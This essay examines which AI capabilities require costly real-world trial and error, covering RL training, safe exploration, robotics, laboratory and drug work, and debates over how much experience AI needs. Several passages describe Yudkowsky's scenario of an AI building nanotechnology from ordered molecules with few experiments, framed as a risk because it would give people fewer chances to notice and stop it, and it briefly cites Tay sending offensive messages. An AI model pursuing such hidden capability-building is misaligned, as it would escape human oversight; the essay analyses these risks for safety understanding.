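# Which capabilities need costly trial and error, and whether they can be trained safely

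## Trials, errors and what they cost

In trial and error, a learner attempts a task, observes the result and adjusts what it does next. Each such attempt is a trial. Children learn to walk this way, and developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems this way too. When the task exists only inside a computer, a system can make millions of attempts in a day, and it hardly matters that most of them fail. In other tasks, a failure may wreck a machine, take months to detect, injure someone, or make further attempts impossible. This matters for AI safety because some abilities may be impossible to acquire without such failures, and developers then have to accept the failures or find a substitute for them.

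### How a model learns, and where its errors come in

A current AI model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights bit by bit so that the outputs improve by some measure. For language models, *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) gives the usual order as pre-training, supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning (RL).

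In pre-training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure then adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a model goes through billions or trillions of examples in this stage, over weeks or months. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns by imitation to reproduce chosen responses to chosen prompts. A robot can also learn by imitation, from recordings of a person doing the job.

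In RL, by contrast, the system acts and receives a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward can come from people's ratings of the output or from an automatic check, such as running code against test cases.

Only RL needs the learner's own errors. A model in pre-training also predicts wrong tokens, but the right token is already in the text and nobody acts on the prediction. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) sets the two training objectives side by side. Prediction scores the model on existing text, while RL scores it on responses it has just produced, so RL can't reward a good response that the model never produces.

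*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek-AI had a model write 16 answers to each question and used a program to check whether each final answer was right. Each answer got credit equal to its reward minus the average reward of the 16, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards. If all 16 answers earn the same reward, the difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that question, so it needs a mix of better and worse answers to learn from. With this method, the model's average score on a mathematics competition for school students rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

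Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) concluded in *Trial without Error* that, without prior knowledge, a "model-free" RL system will not avoid a disastrous action until it has tried that action, or a similar one, and experienced the bad result. Model-free systems build no picture of how the world responds to their actions. A system that does build one might foresee some disasters, much as chemists know to avoid certain compounds that nobody has ever been exposed to. Saunders and colleagues expected imitating a human to give a much safer starting point than random behaviour, but any deviation from the human's example can still be unsafe, and later RL can bring back the dangerous behaviour.

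### Exploration, simulators, transfer and distribution shift

Exploration means taking actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. The simplest method occasionally picks an action at random. Another treats every untried action as promising until experience shows otherwise. Neither method checks whether an action might be dangerous before taking it.

A simulator is a program that imitates some part of the world, so that a learner can crash a virtual helicopter instead of a real one. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world it imitates. Transfer means applying what a system learned on one task or in one setting to another, for instance to controlling a real robot after practice in a simulator.

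Distribution shift is a change between the situations a system trained on and those it meets later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of speech recognisers trained on clean recordings, which do very poorly on noisy ones and are often highly confident in their wrong answers. That confidence is worrying because a system that does not detect when it is likely to be wrong has no basis for acting more cautiously.

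### Four costs of an error

Money is the easiest cost to count. DeepSeek's run made 512 attempts per training step for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts. The run cost $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per processor-hour, or roughly four cents per attempt, whether it succeeded or failed. Physical attempts can also break things. In *Rigid-Soft Interactive Learning for Robust Grasping* (2020), researchers had a rigid gripper make 500 attempts on rigid objects; 136 succeeded, 233 failed, and collisions cut short the other 131. The researchers considered such trials hard to scale up, partly because of the risk of damage to the gripper and the objects, and left the data out of their later experiments.

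Trial and error also takes time, and spending more money can only partly reduce it. The game-playing program AlphaZero needed about 44 million games against itself to beat the best chess program of its day, and according to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025) it played them in about nine hours, or more than 1,300 games a second. A robot arm in *The Grasp Reset Mechanism* (2024) took about a minute for each attempt to pick up an object, including the time to put it back. At that pace, one arm would need some 84 years to make 44 million attempts. Using more arms shortens the wait. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (2016) used between 6 and 14 robots to collect about 800,000 attempts in two months. But running more copies of an experiment in parallel doesn't shorten the wait for a result that takes a year to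 appear.

Trials on real robots can make grasping more reliable. *AutoDex* (2026) used an automated system to test computer-generated grasps on real robot hands, in 3,593 trials with 100 objects. Grasps from the database that these trials validated succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 34% for grasps chosen without any real-world check.

Unlike the first two costs, harm to others falls on people who never agreed to take part in the training. A learner driver who drives slowly is a nuisance, but no driving school would accept hitting a pedestrian as part of learning. The harm need not be physical. Saunders and colleagues cite Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that sent thousands of offensive messages before the company took it down.

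Finally, some errors are irreversible, meaning that no later good performance can make up for them. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) gives the examples of a self-driving car that causes a deadly crash and a medical robot that makes a fatal mistake in surgery. Irreversible errors can also be small. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) includes simulated tasks in which a robot can push an object off the table and out of reach, burn out its own motors, tear a cloth, or tape a box shut before packing it. A person could fix most of these in a minute, but the robot can't fix them on its own. So whether an error is irreversible depends partly on whether someone is there to reset the scene.

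### Cost is not difficulty

A task can be hard to learn even when errors are inexpensive, as in the game of Go. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero started from random play, given only the rules, and overtook AlphaGo Lee, an earlier champion program, after eight hours. It improved by playing against itself, which meant losing an enormous number of games. The computing was expensive, since 5,000 specialised chips generated the games, but losing a game added nothing to the expense.

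For people, cleaning an office is far easier than playing Go, but a robot learning to clean by trial and error could kill someone with a single mistake. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot that, while experimenting with ways to mop, puts the wet mop in an electrical outlet.

Whether errors in a game matter depends on what people care about. Saunders and colleagues note that researchers who train systems on Atari games do not mind if the system dies millions of times while learning. For their own experiments, they defined certain outcomes as catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Without a human overseer, the systems caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each of three games.

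Shaik and Venkataraman tried to separate the two properties by experiment. In one of their simulated tasks, a robot arm moves objects on a table, and nobody puts back what it drops. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of runs that ended with the object permanently lost rose from 0.10 to 0.95. When they added a shelf under the edge, within the arm's reach, the share stayed at zero. This is almost true by definition, since the shelf keeps anything from falling out of reach. More importantly, objects left the table equally often in both versions, so the shelf changed only the consequences of the arm's errors.

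The same work also includes a navigation task in which one method was in danger only during training. The task has a trap that the learner cannot escape at low speed. The method, which plans with a learned model of the world, got caught while it was still exploring, but its finished policy crossed the trap fast enough that it was never caught.

### Expected cost and the chance of survival

Suppose each attempt has a direct cost c and a probability p of an accident that does damage H. One attempt then costs c + pH on average, and N attempts cost

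N(c + pH).

For DeepSeek's run, p times H was close to zero, so the total cost was about N times c. A hypothetical robot might use $1 of power and wear on each attempt and wreck a $5,000 hand once in a thousand attempts. Its average attempt would cost $1 + $5 = $6, with rare accidents accounting for most of the cost.

The formula shows what a remedy does. A learner with better sample efficiency, meaning that it needs fewer trials to reach a given skill, lowers N. Simulation usually lowers c, and attempts made inside the simulator do no real damage. A supervisor who blocks dangerous actions lowers p, but the supervisor's hours add to c and can outweigh everything else. In one of Saunders and colleagues' experiments, a person watched a system learn the video game Pong until a program had the 120 examples of forbidden moves it needed to take over the watching. The learner attempted a forbidden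 move about once in 166 observations and the person took 0.8 seconds over each observation, so the job took around four hours. Collecting examples takes longer when accidents are rarer. If the learner had been cautious from the start, with one such attempt in 100,000 observations, the same job would have taken 110 days.

For ordinary accidents, which someone can pay for and put behind them, the sum is the right tool. It misleads when an accident ends all learning, because it assumes that all N attempts take place. If every attempt carries the same independent risk p, the chance of getting through N of them is

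(1 − p)^N.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of an accident, the chance of avoiding one is about 37% over 100 attempts and 0.7% over 500. Adding up the risk over 500 attempts gives five expected accidents, but there can be at most one, because the first accident, which comes after 100 attempts on average, ends the practice.

Making H large enough to include everything the learner would have gone on to do partly fixes the sum. But H then depends on how much future remains at each step, and the count of attempts still has to stop at the first accident, so the calculation relies on the survival probability anyway. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) makes that probability the objective. In the standard theory of learning from a stream of decisions, the goal is a good sum of payoffs, and a learner may make any number of serious mistakes as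 long as the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Plaut and colleagues instead treat each payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step and ask the learner to maximise the product, which is zero if any payoff is zero, however good the later ones are.

The risk need not stay constant. Shaik and Venkataraman write survival as the product of (1 − risk) over all steps and observe that if the risk never drops below some fixed positive level, the product goes to zero in the long run. If the risk falls fast enough, the product stays above zero. For example, a learner that starts at 1% and cuts its risk by a tenth with every attempt has about a 90% chance of surviving forever. Long-run survival therefore depends largely on whether the learner can learn what is dangerous faster than it encounters it.

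How much an error matters also depends on whether anyone can try again afterward. A program that loses a game of Go can start another. A company with a thousand robots can lose one and keep learning from the rest, though the loss is expensive. Some people who work on AI safety worry about a "first critical try", where failure would prevent anyone from trying again.

### "Concrete Problems" and safe exploration

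*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.), an influential early paper on these risks, lists safe exploration among five practical problems in preventing AI accidents. Safe exploration means avoiding unacceptable errors during learning as well as after it. The paper argues that there is a limit to how bad an exploratory action can be in an Atari game, but in the real world a bad action may destroy the learner or trap it in a state it cannot leave. It adds that standard exploration methods do nothing to avoid such actions, and that more sophisticated exploration could do more harm than random exploration because it can pursue a bad plan consistently over a long period.

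They thought there was hope of solving the problem. It takes very little prior knowledge to see that buying a book about tigers is a safer way to learn about them than buying a tiger. Engineers already use such knowledge when they program a learning helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works when there are only a few possible disasters and the designers know them all in advance, which is unlikely for a system that runs a power grid.

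For those harder cases Amodei and colleagues went through six approaches:

- giving extra weight to the worst outcomes instead of the average one
- learning from demonstrations
- exploring in simulation
- exploring freely only inside a region where the learner can recover from any action
- limiting exploration to actions from which a trusted policy could recover
- asking a human about risky actions

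They thought some real-world exploration would probably always be necessary, because simulators cannot perfectly capture many complex situations. They also thought a human might be too slow, or face too many requests, to check every risky action.

Researchers were working on this problem before 2016, when Amodei and colleagues called it arguably the most studied of their five. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) aimed to reduce car crashes, helicopter crashes and company bankruptcies while the system was still learning. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, a theoretical paper from 2020, presents what it calls a fundamental negative result for the field. *SafeExplorer* (2026) describes a method in which a separate recovery policy takes over when a simulated walking robot is about to fall. The method cut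 falls during training by a factor of about 21 on one simulated body, but only by factors of 2 and 2.8 on two others. The paper claims only to reduce falls, and for cases where no fall is tolerable it points to offline RL, in which the system learns from a fixed record of earlier attempts and makes none of its own.

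## Which abilities have to be learned by failing

Most people fall off a bicycle a few times before they can ride it, because written instructions don't seem to be enough. Engineers rarely need to watch their own bridges collapse, because they can calculate the load in advance, using theory and the records of older bridges (some of which did collapse). Five questions help to predict whether a new ability will be more like cycling or more like bridge-building:

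- Can someone check cheaply and quickly whether an attempt succeeded?
- Do theory or past records predict the result?
- Has anyone written down the knowledge that the task needs?
- Can someone put everything back as it was after a failure?
- Do other people, or opponents, react to what the learner does?

A learner has to fail for itself when theory, records and written knowledge don't supply what it is missing. This is a problem when attempts are slow to check or failures do damage that nobody can undo. Learning to cycle requires failures, but a fall usually causes only a scraped knee.

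Reactions from other people tend to make both problems worse. Bank customers who learn about one kind of fraud become harder to cheat, so last year's records predict less about this year, and no one can make the customers forget what they learned. But an opponent that reacts isn't always an obstacle. AlphaZero trained against opponents that responded to every move, and because they were copies of the program, its developers could run as many as they wanted.

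### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei (2025) proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He calls this the "verifier's law". Many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are much easier to check than to do. Others are harder to check than to do. For example, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

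He breaks verifiability into five conditions: everyone agrees on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions are easy to rank from better to worse. In RL the check supplies the reward, so when a task meets these conditions, developers can adjust a model's weights many times, with a lot of information in each adjustment.

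People can also make a task easier to verify by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key or a good set of test cases. Every later attempt is then easy to score. Wei's main example of what this allows is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by guessing and checking. It worked on problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 smaller ones.

The evidence for the law is weaker than its name suggests. Wei points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to verify. But he also notes that hard-to-verify benchmarks are unlikely to become popular, which leaves few hard-to-verify tasks for comparison. He also gives no measurements to support the word "proportional".

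The law is incomplete, because some tasks are easy to check but hard to learn by RL. A guess at a random 20-character password can be checked instantly and with certainty, but RL would make no progress because every wrong guess earns the same zero and gives no hint about what to try next. Wei's condition about ranking solutions would exclude this task, but he relaxes it for right-or-wrong tasks, arguing that results can be averaged over many examples. Averaging only helps if some attempts succeed.

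An attempt to defuse a bomb also gives fast, unambiguous feedback. Wei's conditions describe the quality of feedback but not what a failed attempt destroys, so the five questions above cover resetting separately.

A quick check may also cover only part of the task. Wei says a layperson can quickly verify whether a website like Instagram is working properly. A layperson can see that the photographs load, but not whether the site stores passwords safely, and unsafe storage might be discovered only after a theft. Training a system on the layperson's check would not reward it for storing passwords safely.

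Finally, the law is about RL, and models don't learn everything through RL. They write competent essays, even though essays can take longer to fact-check than to write and readers disagree about which ones are good. Much of that skill comes from pre-training on text written by people.

### Mathematics, programming and AI research

Mathematics and programming do well on almost all of the questions. Software can compare an answer with a key, run a program against test cases or check a formal proof line by line. Failed attempts do no damage and cost only cents of computing, as in DeepSeek's training, and theorems don't change in response to attempts to prove them. More recently, OpenAI announced that it had solved a longstanding, high-profile mathematical problem, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, though some mathematicians then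 questioned how original the work was.

Automatic checks cover only part of the work in mathematics and programming. A proof checker can confirm that a theorem is true, but not that it was worth proving. A program can pass every test and still be hard to maintain in five years, and programmers learn what makes a program easy to maintain partly by having to maintain bad ones.

AI research resembles programming when the models are small. A researcher can change a training method, train a small model in an hour and check its score. But an improvement on a small model may disappear on a large one, and testing it there is slow because pre-training alone takes weeks or months. DeepSeek's $202,000 run covered only an RL stage, starting from an existing model. Researchers can predict some results from records of how performance changes with model size, and so avoid many of the large runs. A failed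 run can be expensive, but developers can delete the weights and start again if the model could not affect anything outside the experiment.

### Robots and cars

Robots can practise only as fast as their motors move and objects fall, which meant about a minute per attempt for the grasping robot described earlier. From physics, we can predict the path of a thrown ball far better than whether a grip will slip on a particular bottle, and written instructions contain little about how hard to squeeze. In the AutoDex trials, checks on real hands made grasps much more reliable. Human demonstrations and simulated practice can replace many of the real attempts.

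Self-driving cars also have to deal with rare events and with other people, who react to what the car does. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, use these cars as a main example of slow learning from real-world experience. As Prospect magazine describes their argument, the cars took much longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations come up, such as a box falling off the lorry in front.

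Rare events are a problem for checking as well as for learning. Suppose that human drivers have a certain kind of accident once in 10 million miles. A car with the same accident rate would have a chance of

(1 − 1/10,000,000)^N

of driving N miles without one, and this drops to 5% at about 30 million miles. A developer who wants to show with 95% confidence that the car is safer than human drivers therefore needs about 30 million miles without such an accident. A major change to the software may mean starting the count again.

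### AI in the laboratory

In biology and chemistry, AI has become much better at choosing which experiments to run. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two Claude models designed proteins for 15 targets with little human involvement after the first prompt. In laboratory tests, each model had an overall hit rate above 20%, though the rate for individual targets ranged from zero to 90%. Many of the targets were standard ones with plenty of earlier research to draw on.

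Patrick Collison, in *Arc Discoveries*, gives a similar figure for Germinal, an antibody design tool from the Arc Institute, the research organisation he co-founded. Its success rate is up to 22%, and he says that a laboratory might need to screen a few dozen candidates instead of thousands. If each design has an independent chance s of working, the chance that at least one of n designs works is

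1 − (1 − s)^n.

To have a 95% chance of at least one success, a laboratory needs to test 13 designs when the success rate s is 22%, and about 3,000 when s is one in a thousand. Better prediction can therefore remove nearly all the failures. It can't help with the targets where the hit rate was zero. A laboratory could test such designs forever without success, so someone has to find a different method.

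People still do much of the physical work. Anthropic set up a biology laboratory in 2026, and human scientists carry out all of its experiments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. AI chooses some of those experiments. Machines have long handled repetitive jobs such as moving liquids between trays, but fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct are harder to automate. In a CNN report carried by Scripps News, Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, said that "we aren't really close" to robots that can do them. Anthropic says it is investing in ways for AI agents to operate physical devices safely.

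Anthropic's most prominent claim from this laboratory is that Claude discovered an enzyme system with a pattern of repeated DNA resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool (*Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, 23 September 2026). According to Hindustan Times, about 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for a closer look. The same work would take an expert weeks or months. Earlier studies had identified the enzyme at the centre of the system, according to The Indian Express (*Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*), but Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise key features around it, including the repeats and an additional protein.

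A group at the University of Copenhagen disputes how new this is. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who recently finished his doctorate there, told CNN that his unpublished research contained "essentially the same finding". The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported that the group says it had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre says that he put drafts of his dissertation into his private Claude account, but that he can't show that Anthropic took the work. He finds it more plausible that earlier knowledge and human direction played a larger part than Anthropic's phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests.

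If the group's work did influence the search in some way, the 21-hour figure leaves out the ordinary research that came before. By Anthropic's own account, the agents did the part of the job where trials take little effort, since an agent can easily discard an uninteresting stretch of DNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and finding out will take slow laboratory experiments. Outside scientists have not yet reviewed the results.

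### Skills that are hard to write down

Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people can demonstrate more easily than they can explain. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help beginners who lack this knowledge in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to work on practical tasks relevant to biosecurity, without a teacher. Everyone could use the internet and make as many attempts as they liked. Of these participants, 77 were randomly chosen to also have access to the leading models of mid-2025, which score well on written tests of biological knowledge.

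Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks that made up the primary endpoint, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that people may learn skills like judging the health of cells by eye better from watching a demonstration than from reading text.

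This is some evidence that text doesn't convey practical skill, but other results from the trial complicate it. Experts had expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, yet 68.8% of the people with models and 55.3% of those without managed it. The people with models also succeeded about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, so the advice may have replaced some trial and error. In another task, the models often gave wrong information about which materials to use, which is the kind of knowledge that people can write down.

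The trial was also too small for such low success rates. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that models raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (plausible range 0.74 to 2.62). They warn against treating the result as a worst case for current risk, and newer models may well help more. Since no group had a human teacher, the trial couldn't measure how many failures good instruction would have prevented.

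### Drug development

A drug can do exactly what its designers intended in a test tube and still fail in patients. Companies test new drugs on people in three phases: Phase I is mainly about safety, Phase II looks for signs that the drug works, and Phase III tests it on larger groups. Norstella's *Why are clinical development success rates falling?* gives the success rates for 2014 to 2023. Of the drugs that entered each phase, 47% passed Phase I, 28% passed Phase II and 55% passed Phase III. Regulators eventually approved 92% of those that companies submitted. Multiplying the four,

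0.47 × 0.28 × 0.55 × 0.92 ≈ 0.067,

so about 14 out of every 15 drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. These are drugs that already looked promising in the laboratory, which means that the earlier tests are poor predictors of the final result.

The approval rate depends on which drugs one counts. Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) followed 2,092 active ingredients at 18 leading companies between 2006 and 2022 and counted 274 approvals, or about 13 per 100. The rate also varies by disease. In Vivo's *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* puts the chance of approval at 19.1% for blood diseases, 4.7% for cancer and 4.5% for respiratory diseases. It attributes such differences partly to how confident researchers are in the biology of the disease, which fits the idea that good theory reduces the need for failures.

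AI has not yet made an obvious difference to the industry as a whole. According to the data company IQVIA (2026), success rates held steady in 2025, while development times were as long as at any point in the past decade. IQVIA did see a possible benefit for AI-enabled programmes at smaller companies.

Trials are slow partly for statistical reasons. Suppose that patients' results vary with a standard deviation of σ and that a drug improves the average by δ. A trial with the usual 5% threshold and an 80% chance of detecting the improvement needs about

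16(σ/δ)²

patients in each of two groups. If the improvement is half a standard deviation, that is 64 patients per group. If it is a tenth, it is 1,600. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and the first author of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, makes a related point in an essay from 2024. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, says that much of the slowness of trials comes from having to evaluate drugs that barely work, and that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. So AI could shorten trials without predicting their results any better, if it designed drugs with larger effects.

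### Persuasion and running an organisation

A program can practise persuasion in thousands of conversations at once, and researchers can measure whether each person changes a stated opinion or donates money. Hong and colleagues say that randomised trials of language models have already been highly informative about political persuasion. But a changed answer on a questionnaire may not last until the next election. People also adapt. They get tired of a sales pitch and warn their friends about a trick. A negotiator caught lying can't start afresh with the same person.

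By almost every criterion, running an organisation is hard to learn without failing. It may take years to see whether a reorganisation was a good idea, and by then the staff and the market have changed too. Managers can't compare the result with a second copy of the company that carried on as before. They can read plenty of advice, but much of it is too general to predict what will happen in their own company.

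They are also learning slowly how to use AI. In slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan compares this with the electrification of factories, which required companies to change how they organised their work. He cites figures that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. These figures come from an early stage of adoption and are probably too low now, but they illustrate how a tool can reach many people before they have much experience using it at work.

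### How far intelligence can replace experience

In his essay, Amodei considers how quickly science would advance with a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", his term for millions of copies of an AI system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. He thinks several things would still limit progress. Cells grow at their own pace. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little data to choose between them, and it isn't clear that superintelligent physicists would do much better. Chaotic systems are hard for anyone to predict. Legal rules and people's habits change slowly.

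In his view, researchers have to repeat experiments and hardware designs an "irreducible" number of times to learn things that nobody can deduce. If a project needs k rounds of experiments, each depending on the last, and each round takes time L, the project takes at least k × L. Six successive animal studies of four months each take two years, regardless of how many brilliant researchers are available. Greater intelligence can reduce k by making each experiment more informative, and a new method may reduce L.

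Amodei nonetheless expects AI to compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. He estimates that perhaps one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of progress in biology. The same few people often make these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than random search. He adds that many of the discoveries could have come sooner. Scientists knew about CRISPR in the 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it for general gene editing. This argument is reasonable, but it relies on hindsight, since CRISPR is remembered because it worked. To know how many experiments a brilliant researcher could have skipped, we would also have to count the ideas that looked equally promising at the time and failed.

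Narayanan and Kapoor are much less optimistic about speed, arguing in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will take decades to transform most fields. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* summarises their account as a series of steps: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people adopt the products, and organisations and laws change to make use of them. What people learn at the later steps feeds back into research. Narayanan writes in his slides, "Learning from the internet is over. Now AI needs to learn by doing." One of their examples is software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Prospect, such tools often fail when hospitals use them on real patients.

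Amodei, like Narayanan and Kapoor, thinks that some knowledge comes only from acting in the world, and rejects the idea that a very intelligent system would transform everything almost at once. They disagree about how much experience is necessary and how far AI can reduce that amount. Amodei thinks that a drug may need only "a few tries", and that AI could develop better cell and animal tests so that fewer failures happen in people. Narayanan and Kapoor expect experience to build up only as fast as people and institutions adopt new products. Their predictions are also partly about different things, since drugs could be quick to discover while hospitals are still slow to change how they work.

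Amodei's argument is strongest where a few good experiments can settle a question, as with a new laboratory method. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for driving, hospitals and companies, where rare events matter and people react. The table sorts the abilities discussed here roughly from least to most costly to practise.

| Ability | Cost of a failed trial | Available substitute | What still takes real trials |
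|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Cents of computing | Hardly needed, since answer keys and proof checkers make failures cheap | Judging which problems are worth solving |
| Programming | Cents of computing, but more once people rely on the program | Test cases | Security and maintenance over years |
| Persuasion | Minutes, and sometimes a person's trust | Records of past conversations, simulated listeners | Lasting effects, and how people adapt |
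| AI research | Hours for a small model, weeks or months for a large one | Small models, records of how results change with size | Full-scale training runs |
| Handling objects with a robot | About a minute, wear and occasional breakage | Simulators, human demonstrations | Grip and contact with real objects |
| Laboratory technique | Hours or days, and lost materials | Videos, a teacher, advice from a language model | Manual skill and judgement by eye |
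| Protein design | One laboratory test | Design models that draw on earlier experiments | About a dozen tests at a 22% success rate, far more for difficult targets |
| Driving | Anything from a dent to a death | Simulators, recorded driving, a human ready to take over | Rare situations and other drivers' reactions |
| Drug development | Years, large sums and possible harm to volunteers | Cell and animal tests, which are poor predictors | Trials in people |
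| Running an organisation | Years, and possibly the organisation | Case histories, pilot projects in one branch | Most large decisions |

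## Whether a new technology can be designed without failed prototypes

Amodei hopes that a new drug may one day need only a few tries, but he expects some of those tries to fail. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI for more than two decades, thinks a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) could build even a technology that nobody has built before with very little experimentation. His usual example is nanotechnology, by which he means tiny machines with atomically precise parts that can make other machines, including copies of themselves.

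In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that sends designs to companies that make biological molecules to order. Someone mixes the products, they form a crude first factory, and that factory builds better machinery. No prototype fails. He agrees that an AI couldn't learn to do this by practising, because a million failed attempts at nanotechnology would be too expensive. It would have to rely on general abilities learned elsewhere.

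The number of experiments matters for safety because experiments take time and other people can see them. If an AI needed years of work in good laboratories, people would have many chances to notice what it was doing and stop it.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his co-author on a 2025 book about AI risk, give a more cautious version on the book's website, If Anyone Builds It. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* they accept that even very fast and brilliant thinkers must sometimes wait for results. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* they call it only a "best guess" that a superintelligence could work out nanotechnology without a long testing phase, and they grant that a first idea for a very novel and complex design is "almost guaranteed to run into issues somewhere". So the two sides mostly disagree about how many failures it would take.

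The case for a short testing phase depends on four claims:

1. Physics allows such machines.
2. An AI could predict how a new design will behave, using known physics and existing data.
3. A few quick experiments could settle whatever it couldn't predict.
4. People or robots would do the physical work.

### What physics allows

The best evidence that engineered molecular machines are possible is that cells already contain something like them. *If Anyone Builds It* points out that ribosomes assemble proteins by following genetic instructions, and that algae are solar-powered factories that can copy themselves in less than a day. Evolution also misses designs that an engineer could find, because it can only make small changes, each of which has to help. Eric Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992) calculated what machines stiffer than those in cells might do, such as gears made of a few thousand atoms.

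Not everyone finds this convincing. In a brief review, Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found little consensus on whether atomically precise manufacturing is feasible, or on how or when anyone would develop it.

A machine can be physically possible and still take decades of failures to build. In 1959 the physicist Richard Feynman calculated that all the books in the world would fit in a cube 1/200 of an inch wide, at 100 atoms per bit. *If Anyone Builds It* treats this as an impressive prediction. However, the storage element of a 2-terabyte memory card holds only about 1/57 of that information and is nearly five times as wide as Feynman's cube. Feynman was right that storage would shrink, but his calculation didn't show how to make the card, and engineers needed some sixty years of experiments to work that out.

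### What AlphaFold learned from

Critics of the second claim argue that better reasoning can't replace some experiments, because they provide information about how the world works. An AI might need far less data than people do, but it would still need some. In particular, it would need data on how particular molecules stick, bend and react with whatever is around them, which unrelated experiments wouldn't provide.

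Yudkowsky has replied that the same style of reasoning would have ruled out AlphaFold. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein can do. He says people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence could not predict the shape from the chain. He considered predicting the shape the hardest step toward nanotechnology, and claimed only that a superintelligence could do it for proteins chosen because they fold predictably. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which was far from a superintelligence, predicted the shapes of many natural proteins about as accurately as laboratory methods measure them.

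A problem can be within reach even when its physics is too hard to calculate. AlphaFold predicts how a protein folds from learned patterns that link chains to shapes, without calculating the physics atom by atom.

AlphaFold is a weaker reply to the argument about data. AlphaFold 2 trained on about 170,000 protein structures from a public archive that scientists had been filling since 1971. By a common estimate, determining one structure costs about $100,000, so repeating the work would cost around $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares a protein with its relatives in other species. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one often goes along with a change in the other, so the comparison gives clues about the shape. Those clues come from an enormous amount of evolutionary trial and error. Nanomachines have no such archive and no relatives to compare.

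A designer also needs to know more than a protein's shape. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, nobody can reliably tell without a laboratory test whether the bacterium *E. coli* will make a working protein from a gene from the plant *Arabidopsis*. Both are among the most thoroughly studied organisms in biology.

Yudkowsky's point about choosing predictable cases holds up better against these objections. AlphaFold has to deal with whatever proteins nature made, while a designer needs only one design that works and can discard any that are hard to predict. Protein designers already do this, though they still fail on some targets, as happened with the Claude designs described earlier. In 2024 Google DeepMind reported that, for seven targets, between 9% and 88% of the proteins designed by its AlphaProteo system stuck to the target, while none did for an eighth.

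These numbers are impressive for first attempts, but a hit means only that one protein sticks to another. A nanofactory would also need parts that move, take in energy and release things at the right moment.

### Why known physics is so hard to use

In principle, an AI could skip the archive and calculate everything from quantum mechanics, which describes atoms and molecules extremely well. The obstacle is the amount of computing required. Electrons repel one another, so a program can't separately work out where each one is likely to be. It needs a number for every possible combination of their positions.

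Suppose that a program divides space into K points in each of three directions. One electron then requires K³ numbers, two require K³ × K³, and N electrons require

K^(3N).

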